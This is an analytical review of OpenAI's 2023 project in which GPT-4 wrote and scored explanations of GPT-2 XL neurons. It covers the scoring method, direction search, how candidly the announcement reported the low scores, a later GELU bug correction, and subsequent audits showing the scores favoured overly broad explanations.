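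Lee and colleagues made another comparison using OpenAI's neuron puzzles, which are artificial activation patterns with known answers. They turned each explanation and each correct answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. With the original prompt, GPT-4 averaged 0.856 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.842. There were only 19 puzzles, and every prompt they tried scored between 0.84 and 0.87 with either model, so the test reveals little about how large the advantage is.

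A stronger simulator can also raise the score. If a company replaces GPT-4 with a better model as both explainer and simulator, the average score may rise because the explanations are better or because the simulator predicts neuron activations more accurately from the same explanations. To measure how much the explanations have improved, researchers need to keep the simulator fixed.

### Training models with other activation functions

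OpenAI also tried changing the model it wanted to explain by training models with different activation functions, which turn a neuron's weighted sum into its activation. Some of these models got higher explanation scores. According to Bills and colleagues, Gabriel Goh suggested a sparse activation function and Jeff Wu ran the experiments. Pichat and colleagues report that scores increased with sparsity.

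In a sparse model, only a few neurons are active on any given token and the rest are at or near zero. This could raise the score in two ways. Each neuron may be less likely to serve several functions, which would make it easier to explain. Sparsity also removes the small fluctuations that an explanation can't be expected to predict, which could raise the score even if the neurons are no easier to explain.

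The second effect can be large on random text, where slight variation among small activations can lower the score of an explanation that predicts every jump in activation perfectly. If a sparse activation function sets all the small values to zero, the same explanation scores 1, even though the neuron's meaning hasn't changed. The effect is much smaller on top-and-random text, where jumps are more common, so its importance depends on which score OpenAI used.

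Later work suggests that sparsity isn't enough to make neurons easy to explain. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to split a model's activations into many rarely active features. The SAE features were much more interpretable than the neurons, even when the researchers kept only each token's strongest neuron activations and set the rest to zero. However, the researchers applied this sparsity to a finished model, whereas OpenAI trained its models with sparsity, which gives the neurons a chance to take on different roles. Even then, a rarely active neuron can respond to legal phrases, Hebrew and DNA, since the three seldom appear together.

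Higher scores on these models also do not make GPT-2 XL's neurons any easier to explain. The method would not help audit an existing model, because a company would have to train its models with the new activation function from the start and accept any resulting loss of performance.

### Searching for directions instead of neurons

The most dramatic gain came from a project by Gao, who had the idea of looking for "directions" that GPT-4 could explain. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. Its activation on token $t$ is

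$$d_t = \sum_{i=1}^{6400} v_i \, a_{i,t}$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the weight that the direction gives it. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

Combining neurons can separate meanings that individual neurons mix together. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 8 on both legal phrases and Hebrew, neuron B has an activation of 8 on both Hebrew and recipes, and neuron C has an activation of 8 on recipes alone. The combination A − B + C has these activations:

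| Text | A | B | C | A − B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal phrases | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Hebrew | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipes | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

"Legal phrases" is a perfect explanation of the combination, although it is incomplete for neuron A and wrong for the other two.

Gao's search started with a random direction. GPT-4 explained it in the usual way, from the text that activated it most, and then predicted its activations from the explanation. The search then adjusted the 6,400 weights to bring the direction's real activations closer to those predictions. GPT-4 wrote a new explanation for the adjusted direction, and the process repeated.

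The adjustment is possible because the predictions stay fixed while the weights change. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the list of covariances between each neuron's activation and GPT-4's prediction, $C$ the matrix of covariances between neurons, and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation of the predictions. The score of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is then

$$\rho(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{c}}{\sigma_s \sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top} C \, \mathbf{v}}}$$

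The score is a smooth function of the weights, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect it and adjust all the weights to raise it. If $C$ has an inverse, the score for a fixed set of predictions is highest when $\mathbf{v}$ is proportional to $C^{-1}\mathbf{c}$. This is the formula for an ordinary linear regression that fits GPT-4's predictions using the neurons as inputs. With 6,400 weights to choose and only a few hundred tokens, a regression could match almost any predictions exactly, so a high score means little unless it holds on text that wasn't used to choose the weights.

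Atkinson and Feucht report that the search reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718 in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The variance explained rose from about 2% to about 52%.

The scores rose because Gao's search changed what GPT-4 had to explain. The ordinary procedure keeps the neuron fixed and fits an explanation to it. Gao's search also changes the direction to fit the explanation, so it ends up with directions that GPT-4 can describe and predict. The search did not change the explanations or scores of the neurons in layer 10.

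The average of 0.718 doesn't measure whether the directions duplicate one another or how much of layer 10's activity they cover, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 could explain most of what the layer does. Replacing all 6,400 neurons with directions without losing anything would generally take 6,400 directions, none of which is just a combination of the others. A search that starts at random might keep finding the same few easy ones. Even if it found a different direction each time, the ones GPT-4 explains well could leave out most of the layer's activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) includes both concerns in its five criteria for judging a set of features, which should not duplicate one another and should together cover what the model represents.

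The experiment helps explain why the neurons scored so badly. GPT-4 was the explainer and simulator for both neurons and directions, and the procedure produced high scores for suitable directions. The low neuron scores therefore can't all be due to a general inability to explain or predict activations. This makes it more likely that many neurons have no good short description. But the search favours directions that are easy for GPT-4 to explain and simulate, so a better explainer might still succeed with some of the neurons that GPT-4 explained poorly.

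### How far the results supported OpenAI's hope

OpenAI hoped that machine-learning techniques and more capable models would improve the explanations. In its experiments, revising explanations and using stronger models to write them both raised scores. Explanations written by people also scored higher than GPT-4's, so at least some neurons had better explanations than the ones GPT-4 wrote.

These are also the only results directly about GPT-2 XL's neurons. The slow gains from larger explainers and the modest gain from revision are unlikely to raise the average score from 0.15 to near 0.8. OpenAI might have raised scores further by combining the two methods, but the gains could easily overlap, since a stronger explainer makes fewer of the mistakes that revision corrects.

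The results from sparse models and directions are more promising, but for a different project than explaining individual neurons. They suggest that language models contain patterns GPT-4 can explain, and that researchers may find more of them if they look beyond individual neurons. This approach would not require any improvement in GPT-4.

The human baseline is the strongest reason to doubt that the neurons can be explained well. The human contractors' explanations also scored low, so an explainer as good as a person would still have left most of GPT-2 XL's neurons poorly explained.

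## How the announcement presented the low scores (May to August 2023)

OpenAI said in its May 2023 announcement that most of the explanations scored poorly. This took up half a sentence, about 300 words into an announcement of roughly 750, and OpenAI gave no average score in the text.

### The title and the summary

OpenAI gave the announcement the same title as the paper, "Language models can explain neurons in language models". Because the title says "can", one good explanation of one neuron would be enough to make it true. But few readers would guess from it that a typical explanation accounts for about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Adding "some" before "neurons" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

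In the two-sentence summary below the title, OpenAI says it is releasing "these (imperfect) explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2". "Imperfect" is accurate, but it would also be accurate for explanations with an average score of 0.9, and the brackets make it look like ordinary modesty. "Every neuron" is also accurate, since every neuron has an explanation, but readers could easily misread it as meaning that every neuron has a good one.

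The next three paragraphs explain why interpretability matters and why people can't inspect large models by hand. They end with a prediction that as models become more intelligent, "we will find better explanations". OpenAI hedges many of its other statements about the future with "hope" or "believe", but not this one. Readers also see this prediction before any of the results that show how bad the explanations are.

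### The results in the order OpenAI gave them

The first weakness OpenAI mentions in its results concerns particular parts of a network. It says scoring lets researchers measure how well the method works in different parts and improve it where neurons are "currently poorly explained". As an example, it says the method works poorly for larger models. A reader who stopped here would probably think the method worked well on most of GPT-2 and had trouble elsewhere.

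The next paragraph corrects that impression. It begins, "Although the vast majority of our explanations score poorly", and then states OpenAI's belief that it can use machine-learning techniques to "further improve" its ability to produce explanations. The low scores appear in a subordinate clause, before a main clause about improvement. The word "further" also implies that the explanations have already improved somewhat.

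OpenAI then lists three ways to raise the scores: revising explanations, using larger models to write them, and changing the activation function of the model under study. It does not say how much each one raised the scores. Under the second item, OpenAI also admits that GPT-4's explanations are worse than those people write, but treats this as good news, "suggesting room for improvement".

That inference leaves out the low scores that human explanations also received in the study, as Pichat and colleagues report. Even if automated explanations had matched human ones, most neurons would still have been poorly explained. OpenAI had the human results when it wrote the announcement, but it used only the part that supported its hopes.

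After a paragraph about the data and code, OpenAI reports finding over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8. It does not give the percentage, though readers can calculate it from the total in that earlier paragraph. "Over 1,000" sounds like a lot to someone who doesn't do the calculation.

OpenAI then plays down its success by adding that most of these neurons "are not very interesting", which means the method worked best where there was least to learn. Readers could not have inferred this from the scores, so a company that only wanted to impress people would have left it out.

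### The limits under "Outlook"

The last part of the announcement has the heading "Outlook", and most of it is about limitations. OpenAI lists four:

- Short explanations may not suit neurons with complex behavior, including neurons that respond to many things or to a concept people have no words for.
- The method relates a neuron's activation to the text but not to its later effects in the model, and it does not yet cover circuits, which are groups of neurons and attention heads that work together.
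- It does not explain the mechanism behind a neuron's behavior, so even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.
- It takes a lot of computing power.

The four limitations take up more than a fifth of the announcement, but only the first helps explain why the scores were low. The other three would still apply if every explanation had scored 1. OpenAI does not repeat under this heading that most explanations scored poorly, so someone who skipped to the limitations could conclude that the explanations were good within those limits.

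The list also omits that GPT-4 tended to write explanations that were too broad and made mistakes as a simulator. OpenAI hints that the scores depend partly on the simulator when it says that high-scoring explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activations "according to GPT-4", but a newcomer could easily miss this.

At the end of the announcement, OpenAI says it wants to use interpretability to find safety problems in its largest models, but has "a long way to go" before these techniques can reveal behavior such as dishonesty.

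The paper disclosed more than the announcement, including the human scores, the problem with broad explanations, and the average for layer 10 that Atkinson and Feucht give. It also contained a sharper warning than the announcement's, quoted by The Decoder, that without an account of mechanisms the explanations "could cause our understanding to generalize incorrectly". Readers could follow a link to the paper, but a company writes an announcement for people who may never do so, and the announcement should be fair to them by itself.

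### Tests of candour

To judge whether OpenAI was candid, it helps to ask whether the company stated the weakness, put it where people would see it, gave a number, let outsiders check, and corrected errors found later.

OpenAI stated the weakness clearly: "The vast majority of our explanations score poorly." The sentence has no technical terms or hedges, and it covers the whole set of explanations. OpenAI could have written only that scores varied between neurons, which would have been true but told readers almost nothing.

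It is more doubtful whether the announcement made the low scores prominent enough. The admission is two-fifths of the way through the text, in the results, which is a reasonable place to look for it. But it is missing from the title and the summary, the parts that other people copy. When a member of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, started a discussion of the work, the opening post consisted of the title, the summary and a link, and the only sign of the low scores was the word "imperfect".

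The announcement's text gives the total number of neurons, the threshold of 0.8 and the minimum number of explanations above it, but omits the average score of about 0.15. Readers couldn't tell from the text whether the other 306,000 explanations averaged 0.6 or 0.1, though some may have seen scores in the accompanying illustrations. The text also doesn't say that the score is a correlation, so readers could easily mistake 0.8 for 80% accuracy. The Decoder called the score an "explanation rate".

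OpenAI did best at making its results easy to check. It could easily have published only the thousand or so good explanations, but it released every explanation with its score, so outsiders could find the failures themselves.

Checking the average score took some effort, though. According to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI stored the explanations in a separate file for each neuron, so an outsider had to download and read 307,200 files to calculate the average. OpenAI also warned that users might see an error about missing credentials, which they might be able to fix by signing up for an account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These steps were a small obstacle for a research group, but they made the average practically unavailable to a journalist with a deadline.

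The remaining question, about corrections, did not arise until August.

### Frank reporting or a success story

There is a good case that OpenAI reported the result frankly. It volunteered that most explanations scored poorly, that GPT-4 did worse than people, that the method got worse on larger models, and that the successes were mostly dull. It also released the data critics needed to prove all this. It mostly labelled its optimistic statements as beliefs or hopes. The title can also be defended, because researchers often announce that something is possible before anyone can do it well, and the project did show that a language model could write and score explanations of neurons without human involvement.

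The announcement can also be criticized for its emphasis. OpenAI pairs nearly every weakness with a reason for optimism. It follows the low scores with a list of improvements, and it presents the fact that GPT-4 did worse than people as room to improve. After mentioning interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand, it hopes that better explanations will "rapidly uncover" how the model works. No sentence is false, but a reader who remembers only the general impression will remember a promising method with some flaws, even though the typical explanation was nearly useless for predicting a neuron's activations.

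OpenAI also had a reason to prefer the optimistic version. The project showcased OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research with AI, and a title reporting that GPT-4 failed to explain most neurons would have drawn attention to the gap between that plan and what the company could do.

OpenAI admitted the failure in the announcement's plainest sentence, so this evidence does not make the announcement deceptive. The title and the bare count of 1,000 are ordinary salesmanship, and anyone who reads the whole text can correct for them. Leaving out the human result is a more serious fault, because that result bears directly on whether the low scores were likely to rise, and readers could find it only by opening the paper.

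### What early readers took from it

Early reports show how easily people could find OpenAI's admission of the low scores. The Independent, a general newspaper, covered it in *ChatGPT creators try to use artificial intelligence to explain itself*. The headline also mentions "major problems", and the article says that most of the explanations "went badly".

However, The Independent's headline is weaker evidence than it seems. The line beneath it raises the possibility that a chatbot uses concepts people have no names for, and the article returns to this idea twice. OpenAI had offered the idea as one of two possible reasons a short explanation might fail. The Independent seems to have found it at least as newsworthy as the low scores.

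SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI is using GPT-4 to explain the behavior of large language models* (2023) reported that the tool could explain only about 1,000 neurons "with a high degree of confidence", and that a lot of work remained on the other 306,000, a figure OpenAI had left readers to work out. "Confidence" is the wrong word, because the score measures how well GPT-4's predictions matched the activations, not how sure GPT-4 was. But the proportions are right, and the article conveys them better than the announcement does.

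Other readers did not mention the low scores. The Decoder reported the 1,000 neurons and said in a subheading that GPT-4 did worse than people, but it did not say that most explanations scored poorly. The software developer Simon Willison called the paper "fascinating" on his blog the day it was published, and quoted a passage about how OpenAI had sorted the explanations into clusters and had GPT-4 label each one. Labelled clusters can look just as tidy when the explanations in them are wrong. Willison's note was only a few lines long, however, so his omission of the scores proves little.

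The most optimistic version came from the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. Its episode *Bayes Blast 13* (2023) has the subtitle "GPT-4 maps every neuron in GPT-2", and the hosts described the news as good for the prospects of avoiding an AI catastrophe. OpenAI had used the phrase "every neuron" to describe a dataset, but the word "maps" turns it into a claim that GPT-4 had worked out what all the neurons do.

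Views varied most in the LessWrong discussion, *New OpenAI Paper*. One participant said that, for now, "the approach basically doesn't work". Another thought that GPT-6 would probably be able to explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. A score of 0.5 would still be modest, since it corresponds to only a quarter of the variance. Someone questioned in reply whether such scores were possible, since neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

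In a longer comment, one reader welcomed the project as a sign that OpenAI took alignment seriously, but expected little from the method. The commenter imagined researchers analysing a few neurons by hand, writing down the procedure, and having GPT-4 repeat it on all the others. The commenter thought this could fail if each neuron needed a different kind of analysis, leaving no general procedure to follow, or if researchers learned everything useful from the first few neurons. In either case, the commenter wrote, the result would be "a cute mountain of data" of no particular value.

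Participants also argued about whether a model can explain another model as capable as itself. One thought that a smarter model uses more sophisticated methods, so explaining it takes more intelligence. Another replied that a larger model has more neurons, but each one isn't necessarily harder to explain. If every neuron just combined two neurons from the layer below, a neuron in layer 32 would do something complicated in terms of the original text, but anyone who already understood layer 31 could easily describe it.

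That reply depends on having good explanations of all the earlier layers, which OpenAI did not have. Its method also explained each neuron from the text alone, without using the explanations of the neurons below it, so explaining the earlier layers did not make a neuron in a late layer any easier to explain. A method that used those explanations might work better, but the argument is no reason to expect higher scores from OpenAI's method.

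In August, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) made a more fundamental criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He counted OpenAI's paper among attempts at "enumerative safety", which means listing everything a model represents and checking the list for dangerous items. He argued that researchers had already labelled the neurons of vision models automatically, and that this had done little to make those models safer. He also doubted that a label could show whether a model is dangerous, because a neuron that responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun.

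This objection would apply even if all 307,200 explanations had scored 1, because it is about the project's purpose rather than its execution. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new scientific research, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. His reply is a fair defence of studying neurons, but it could defend almost any basic research, so it gives little reason to choose neurons in particular.

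The reactions suggest that the announcement disclosed the weakness but not prominently. People who read the results closely found it without outside help, but those who relied on the title and summary could easily miss it. The podcast's subtitle, for example, used OpenAI's own phrase and was badly wrong.

### The correction of 30 August 2023

Almost four months after publication, OpenAI reported in the README of its code repository that a bug had affected how it ran the GPT-2 models "used for the paper and for these datasets". The bug therefore affected both GPT-2 XL and the smaller model that OpenAI had added in July.

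The problem was in the GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), the fixed curve that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its activation. GPT-2's original code calculates it as

$$\text{GELU}(x) = \frac{x}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\left(x + 0.044715\,x^3\right)\right)\right)$$

where $x$ is the weighted sum. OpenAI had used an "optimized" version instead, which gives slightly different values. It did not name the formula, but one common shortcut is $x/(1+e^{-1.702x})$. For a weighted sum of 2.2, the original formula gives 2.170 and this shortcut gives 2.149. The gap of about 0.02 is close to the largest that the two formulas can produce from the same input.

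OpenAI said that the model behaved very similarly with either version. For GPT-2 Small, it published the sizes of the errors in the activations, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces:

| Percentile | Error in the activation |
|---|---|
| 50th (median) | 0.0090 |
| 90th | 0.0252 |
| 99th | 0.0839 |
| 99.9th | 0.1736 |

If OpenAI did use the common shortcut, the larger errors in this table are too big to come from a single calculation and probably built up as each layer passed slightly wrong numbers to the next. The errors could be larger in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers compared with 12 in GPT-2 Small, but OpenAI published no figures for GPT-2 XL.

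The errors could have affected both the explanations and the scores. They probably had little effect on the explanations, because GPT-4 received activations only as whole numbers from 0 to 10. If a neuron's highest activation is 5, each step on that scale is worth 0.5, so an error of 0.009 will rarely change the whole number.

The effect on a score depends on how much the neuron's activation varies. If the errors are unrelated to both the activations and GPT-4's predictions, then

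$$\rho_{\text{published}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{correct}}}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_a^2}}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\sigma_a$ is that of the correct activations. The percentiles for GPT-2 Small suggest that $\sigma_e$ is roughly 0.02. For a neuron whose activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, the bug would lower the score by less than 0.1%, so a score of 0.15 would still be 0.15 after rounding. For a neuron that barely varies on the scoring text, with a standard deviation of 0.03, a correct score of 0.15 would fall to about 0.125.

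Random-only scores are therefore more susceptible to the bug than top-and-random scores, because the strongest excerpts ensure plenty of variation. Even if the errors were several times larger in GPT-2 XL, most top-and-random scores would barely change, so the bug is very unlikely to be why the average was so low.

OpenAI deserves credit for reporting a mistake that outsiders might never have noticed, and for measuring it. But its README doesn't mention new scores for GPT-2 XL, so the published ones are probably still based on the slightly wrong activations. OpenAI also put the correction only where users of the code and data would see it. As of June 2026, the announcement had no note about the bug.

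## Later tests of what the scores meant (September 2023 to 2026)

Later tests suggest that OpenAI's scores overstated the quality of the highest-scoring explanations. The scores may also have understated how well some low-scoring neurons can be explained, because a different explanation or a better simulator can sometimes raise a score a great deal. The evidence that the high scores were overstated is stronger.

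### An audit of the best explanations

In September 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's correction, Huang and colleagues published an audit of 300 explanations, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They therefore tested OpenAI's method only where it appeared to work best. Two of the OpenAI authors, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, discussed the evaluation with them.

The researchers treated each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one, then recorded whether the neuron activated there. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron did activate and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each word fit the explanation. They checked the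 test sentences by hand, judged over 95% valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

This gives two measures, which the F1 score combines:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{cases that fit and activate}}{\text{cases that fit}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{cases that fit and activate}}{\text{cases that activate}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

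The 300 explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. The neurons therefore stayed inactive on about 36% of the words where the explanations predicted activation. About half of the words that did activate the neurons did not fit the explanations.

Many of the failures occurred in ordinary English. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". The neuron activates on "most" in a sentence about what a lottery is for most people, but not in "She is the most talented artist in the group". Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other explanations.

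The researchers also inspected 100 explanations whose neurons activated on text that did not fit. In at least six cases, the neuron responded to the opposite of what GPT-4 had described. One explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron activated about as strongly when the researchers replaced "negligible impact" with "drastic impact". GPT-4 had apparently identified the right topic, the size of a change, but described only small changes. The neuron for "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", so it may partly detect phrases that begin with "on". In most cases, though, the extra words were related to each other but not to the explanation, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron.

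Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. This makes high recall somewhat harder to achieve, because an explanation of a neuron's strong activations is penalized for every faint one it omits. But it makes high precision easier, since even a faint activation counts as a successful prediction. The threshold is therefore unlikely to explain the 36% failure rate.

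The explanations did contain real information, since pairing them with randomly chosen neurons gave an average F1 of 0.00. The researchers also predicted from several neurons at once, using a weighted combination fitted to each explanation. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons whose explanations had similar meanings, but it also reached 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Information about a concept seems to be so widespread in a layer that a group of neurons can reveal it even if none of their explanations mention the concept.

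Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, which is not clearly different from zero in a sample of that size. Within this group, a higher score was therefore no sign of a more accurate explanation. But all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, so the result does not show that the score was useless over its full range. An explanation that scored 0.3 may well be worse than one that scored 0.9.

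Some explanations are too vague to test strictly. More than 30% of those OpenAI released contain the words "related to". The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Others begin with a general category and then narrow it, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

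### A wrong explanation with a perfect score

Huang and colleagues give an invented example of an explanation that is half wrong but still scores 1. The neuron activates only on "2000", but the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If the test contains equal numbers of each year, the explanation's precision is 0.50.

OpenAI scored explanations on five excerpts with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", which the explanation predicts correctly. The error lowers the score only if "2001" also turns up. If a share $p$ of random excerpts contains it, the chance of finding it in at least one of five is

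$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it, so they almost always provide no evidence against the explanation.

Even when "2001" does turn up, the score falls only a little. Suppose each of the five strongest excerpts contains "2000" once, the neuron activates equally strongly each time, and the simulator follows the explanation exactly. The ten excerpts have 640 tokens in total. The score then depends on how often "2001" appears:

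| Appearances of "2001" | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.79 |

It takes three false predictions in a sample of only ten excerpts to bring the score below 0.8.

The example leaves out that text mentioning 2000 is more likely than other text to mention 2001, so OpenAI's method may reveal the error using only the strongest excerpts. This is less likely when the false predictions concern words from unrelated contexts. For instance, the neuron for "color-related words" activates on "violet" in a sentence about the sky but not on "magenta" in one about a garden.

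The problem comes more from the choice of text than from the correlation. On a very large random sample in which both years are equally common, the same explanation would score about 0.71, because half of its predictions would be false.

### Swapping activations to test for a causal role

An explanation can correctly describe when a neuron activates without describing anything the model uses. To test for a causal role, Huang and colleagues transferred activations from one prompt to another. In their example, they run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record a neuron's activation. They then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", replacing that neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

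The tests used groups of neurons, because a model usually spreads a concept over many of them. The researchers chose a few broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. For each concept they devised tasks that GPT-2 XL could do without error, such as naming the capital of a country or putting a verb in the past tense. They then swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons, from 1% to 100%, on 256 pairs of prompts for each task, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

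The test compared three ways of deciding which neurons to swap first. One used GPT-4's explanations and their scores, another chose at random, and the third chose neurons that activated strongly on the relevant words and weakly on others. Choosing by explanation did about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. It did better than chance only for numbers, where it still did far worse than choosing by activation.

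Choosing neurons by activation had an advantage, because the researchers measured the activations on the test prompts. GPT-4 wrote its explanations from other text, without information about the tasks. But random choice had no such advantage either, and using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit worked only slightly better than choosing at random.

The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. This result is weaker evidence against the explanations, since the other 6,399 neurons in the layer still carry information about the original prompt. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched a concept accounted for about 80% of the effect, but that is more than a thousand neurons.

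### Why the score favours broad explanations

OpenAI's researchers reached a similar view in June 2024, when *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* stated that the 2023 score "disproportionately depends on recall". The paper illustrated this with the "don't stop" example and added that the problem gets worse as features become rarer and more specific. Six of the ten people who wrote the 2023 paper, including Leo Gao and Jeff Wu, also wrote this one.

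The following month, EleutherAI also called OpenAI's scoring method "biased toward recall", and tested two cheaper methods on the features of sparse autoencoders. In "detection", a language model reads an explanation and decides which of several excerpts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the model decides whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. Neither method solves the problem, as EleutherAI admits, because both still rely on random excerpts to expose false predictions.

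EleutherAI also gave a model only the explanation of a feature and had it write ten examples of text that should activate that feature. This test resembles Huang and colleagues' test of precision and had a similar result. A substantial share of the 300 explanations did not lead to text that activated the feature. The model that wrote the examples may have been partly responsible, but some explanations probably left out a context that the feature needs.

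OpenAI's type of score did better in a comparison with human ratings. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, people rated 81 explanations against at least five excerpts each. The ranking from OpenAI's type of score had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. Of the two newer, cheaper methods, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.69 and detection 0.59.

The most systematic study of such measures is *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025). They started with neurons whose best description they knew and a list of the inputs that fit it. They then either removed half the entries at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, or added random entries until the list was twice as long, to imitate one that is too broad. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both cases, on real neurons and on idealised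 ones.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test of how reliably each measure ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores almost 0.

| Measure | Score falls when the list is too short (real neurons) | Score falls when the list is too long (real neurons) | Ranking of correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
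| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Recall alone | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

Correlation came first among the measures in the ranking test. With top-and-random inputs, it failed and ranked explanations slightly worse than recall alone. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why Huang and colleagues found fairly low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI had scored highly.

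The cause is the same as in the "2001" example. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept occurs in one input in 1,000 and the damaged list has twice as many entries, the chance that any of the 25 random inputs is a false entry is only about 2.5%. If none of them is, the score should stay the same.

Their test may somewhat exaggerate the fault in OpenAI's case. The neuron was inactive on most tokens in each of OpenAI's strongest 64-token excerpts, so scoring on these excerpts could reveal some false predictions. The damaged lists were also artificial, although the researchers got nearly identical results when they replaced the right concept with a real broader category.

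Getting a usable score from ten excerpts meant accepting the bias. A much larger random sample would have avoided it, but GPT-4 would have had to make predictions for far more text.

Newer scores can have the opposite problem. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the benchmark SAEBench scores by the share of excerpts that a language model correctly classifies as activating or not. This kind of plain accuracy failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. If a feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, a model can be right 99.9% of the time by always answering "no". How much this matters for SAEBench depends on its mix of activating and non-activating excerpts.

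### Human ratings with the same weakness

People can overlook false predictions for the same reason. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most human studies show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron in an image model responds to cats and dogs, and the proposed explanation is "animals". Every picture the raters see contains an animal, so the explanation looks perfect. They never see pictures of other animals, such as bears or flamingos, that leave the neuron inactive.

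Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI had supported its score by showing that people preferred higher-scoring explanations. If those people judged mainly from the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, they relied on the same incomplete evidence the score was based on. Their agreement with the score would be a poor check on whether the explanations were too broad.

Showing people a fair sample is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $600 to have three people label every image in a dataset for a single neuron and explanation. They reduced the cost by choosing the images likely to matter most and then correcting for the choice:

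$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Here $h(x)$ is what image $x$ contributes to the correlation, $p(x)$ is its probability in a random sample, and $q(x)$ is its probability in the deliberately uneven one. If an image is 100 times as likely to appear in the uneven sample, it counts for one hundredth as much. The average is then the same as for a random sample, but it takes far fewer images to calculate.

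The correction suggests that oversampling the top excerpts was not a mistake in itself, because OpenAI could have given them less weight when it calculated the score. But only five random excerpts represented nearly all the other text, so the corrected score would have been extremely noisy. OpenAI would still have needed more excerpts, or a way to pick ones likely to contain false predictions.

The 2025 version of the study claims a total saving of about 150-fold, partly from a better way of combining ratings from people who make mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations*, a later version by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues for the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, reports a saving of about 40-fold. Both versions cover only image models, so the saving may differ for text models, but the argument about top-activating inputs still applies to them.

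### A simpler prompt

The studies so far suggest that high scores were too high. In October 2023, Lee and colleagues tested one reason the scores might have been too low. They wrote four new explainer prompts, and a simpler one that left out OpenAI's columns of numbers did best overall.

They tried each prompt on random neurons and on neurons with a published score above 0.35. The second group has above-average scores, but many of them are far below 0.8.

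| Explainer and prompt | Random neurons | Neurons with a published score above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's prompt | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5, simpler prompt | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's prompt | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4, simpler prompt | 0.124 | 0.225 |

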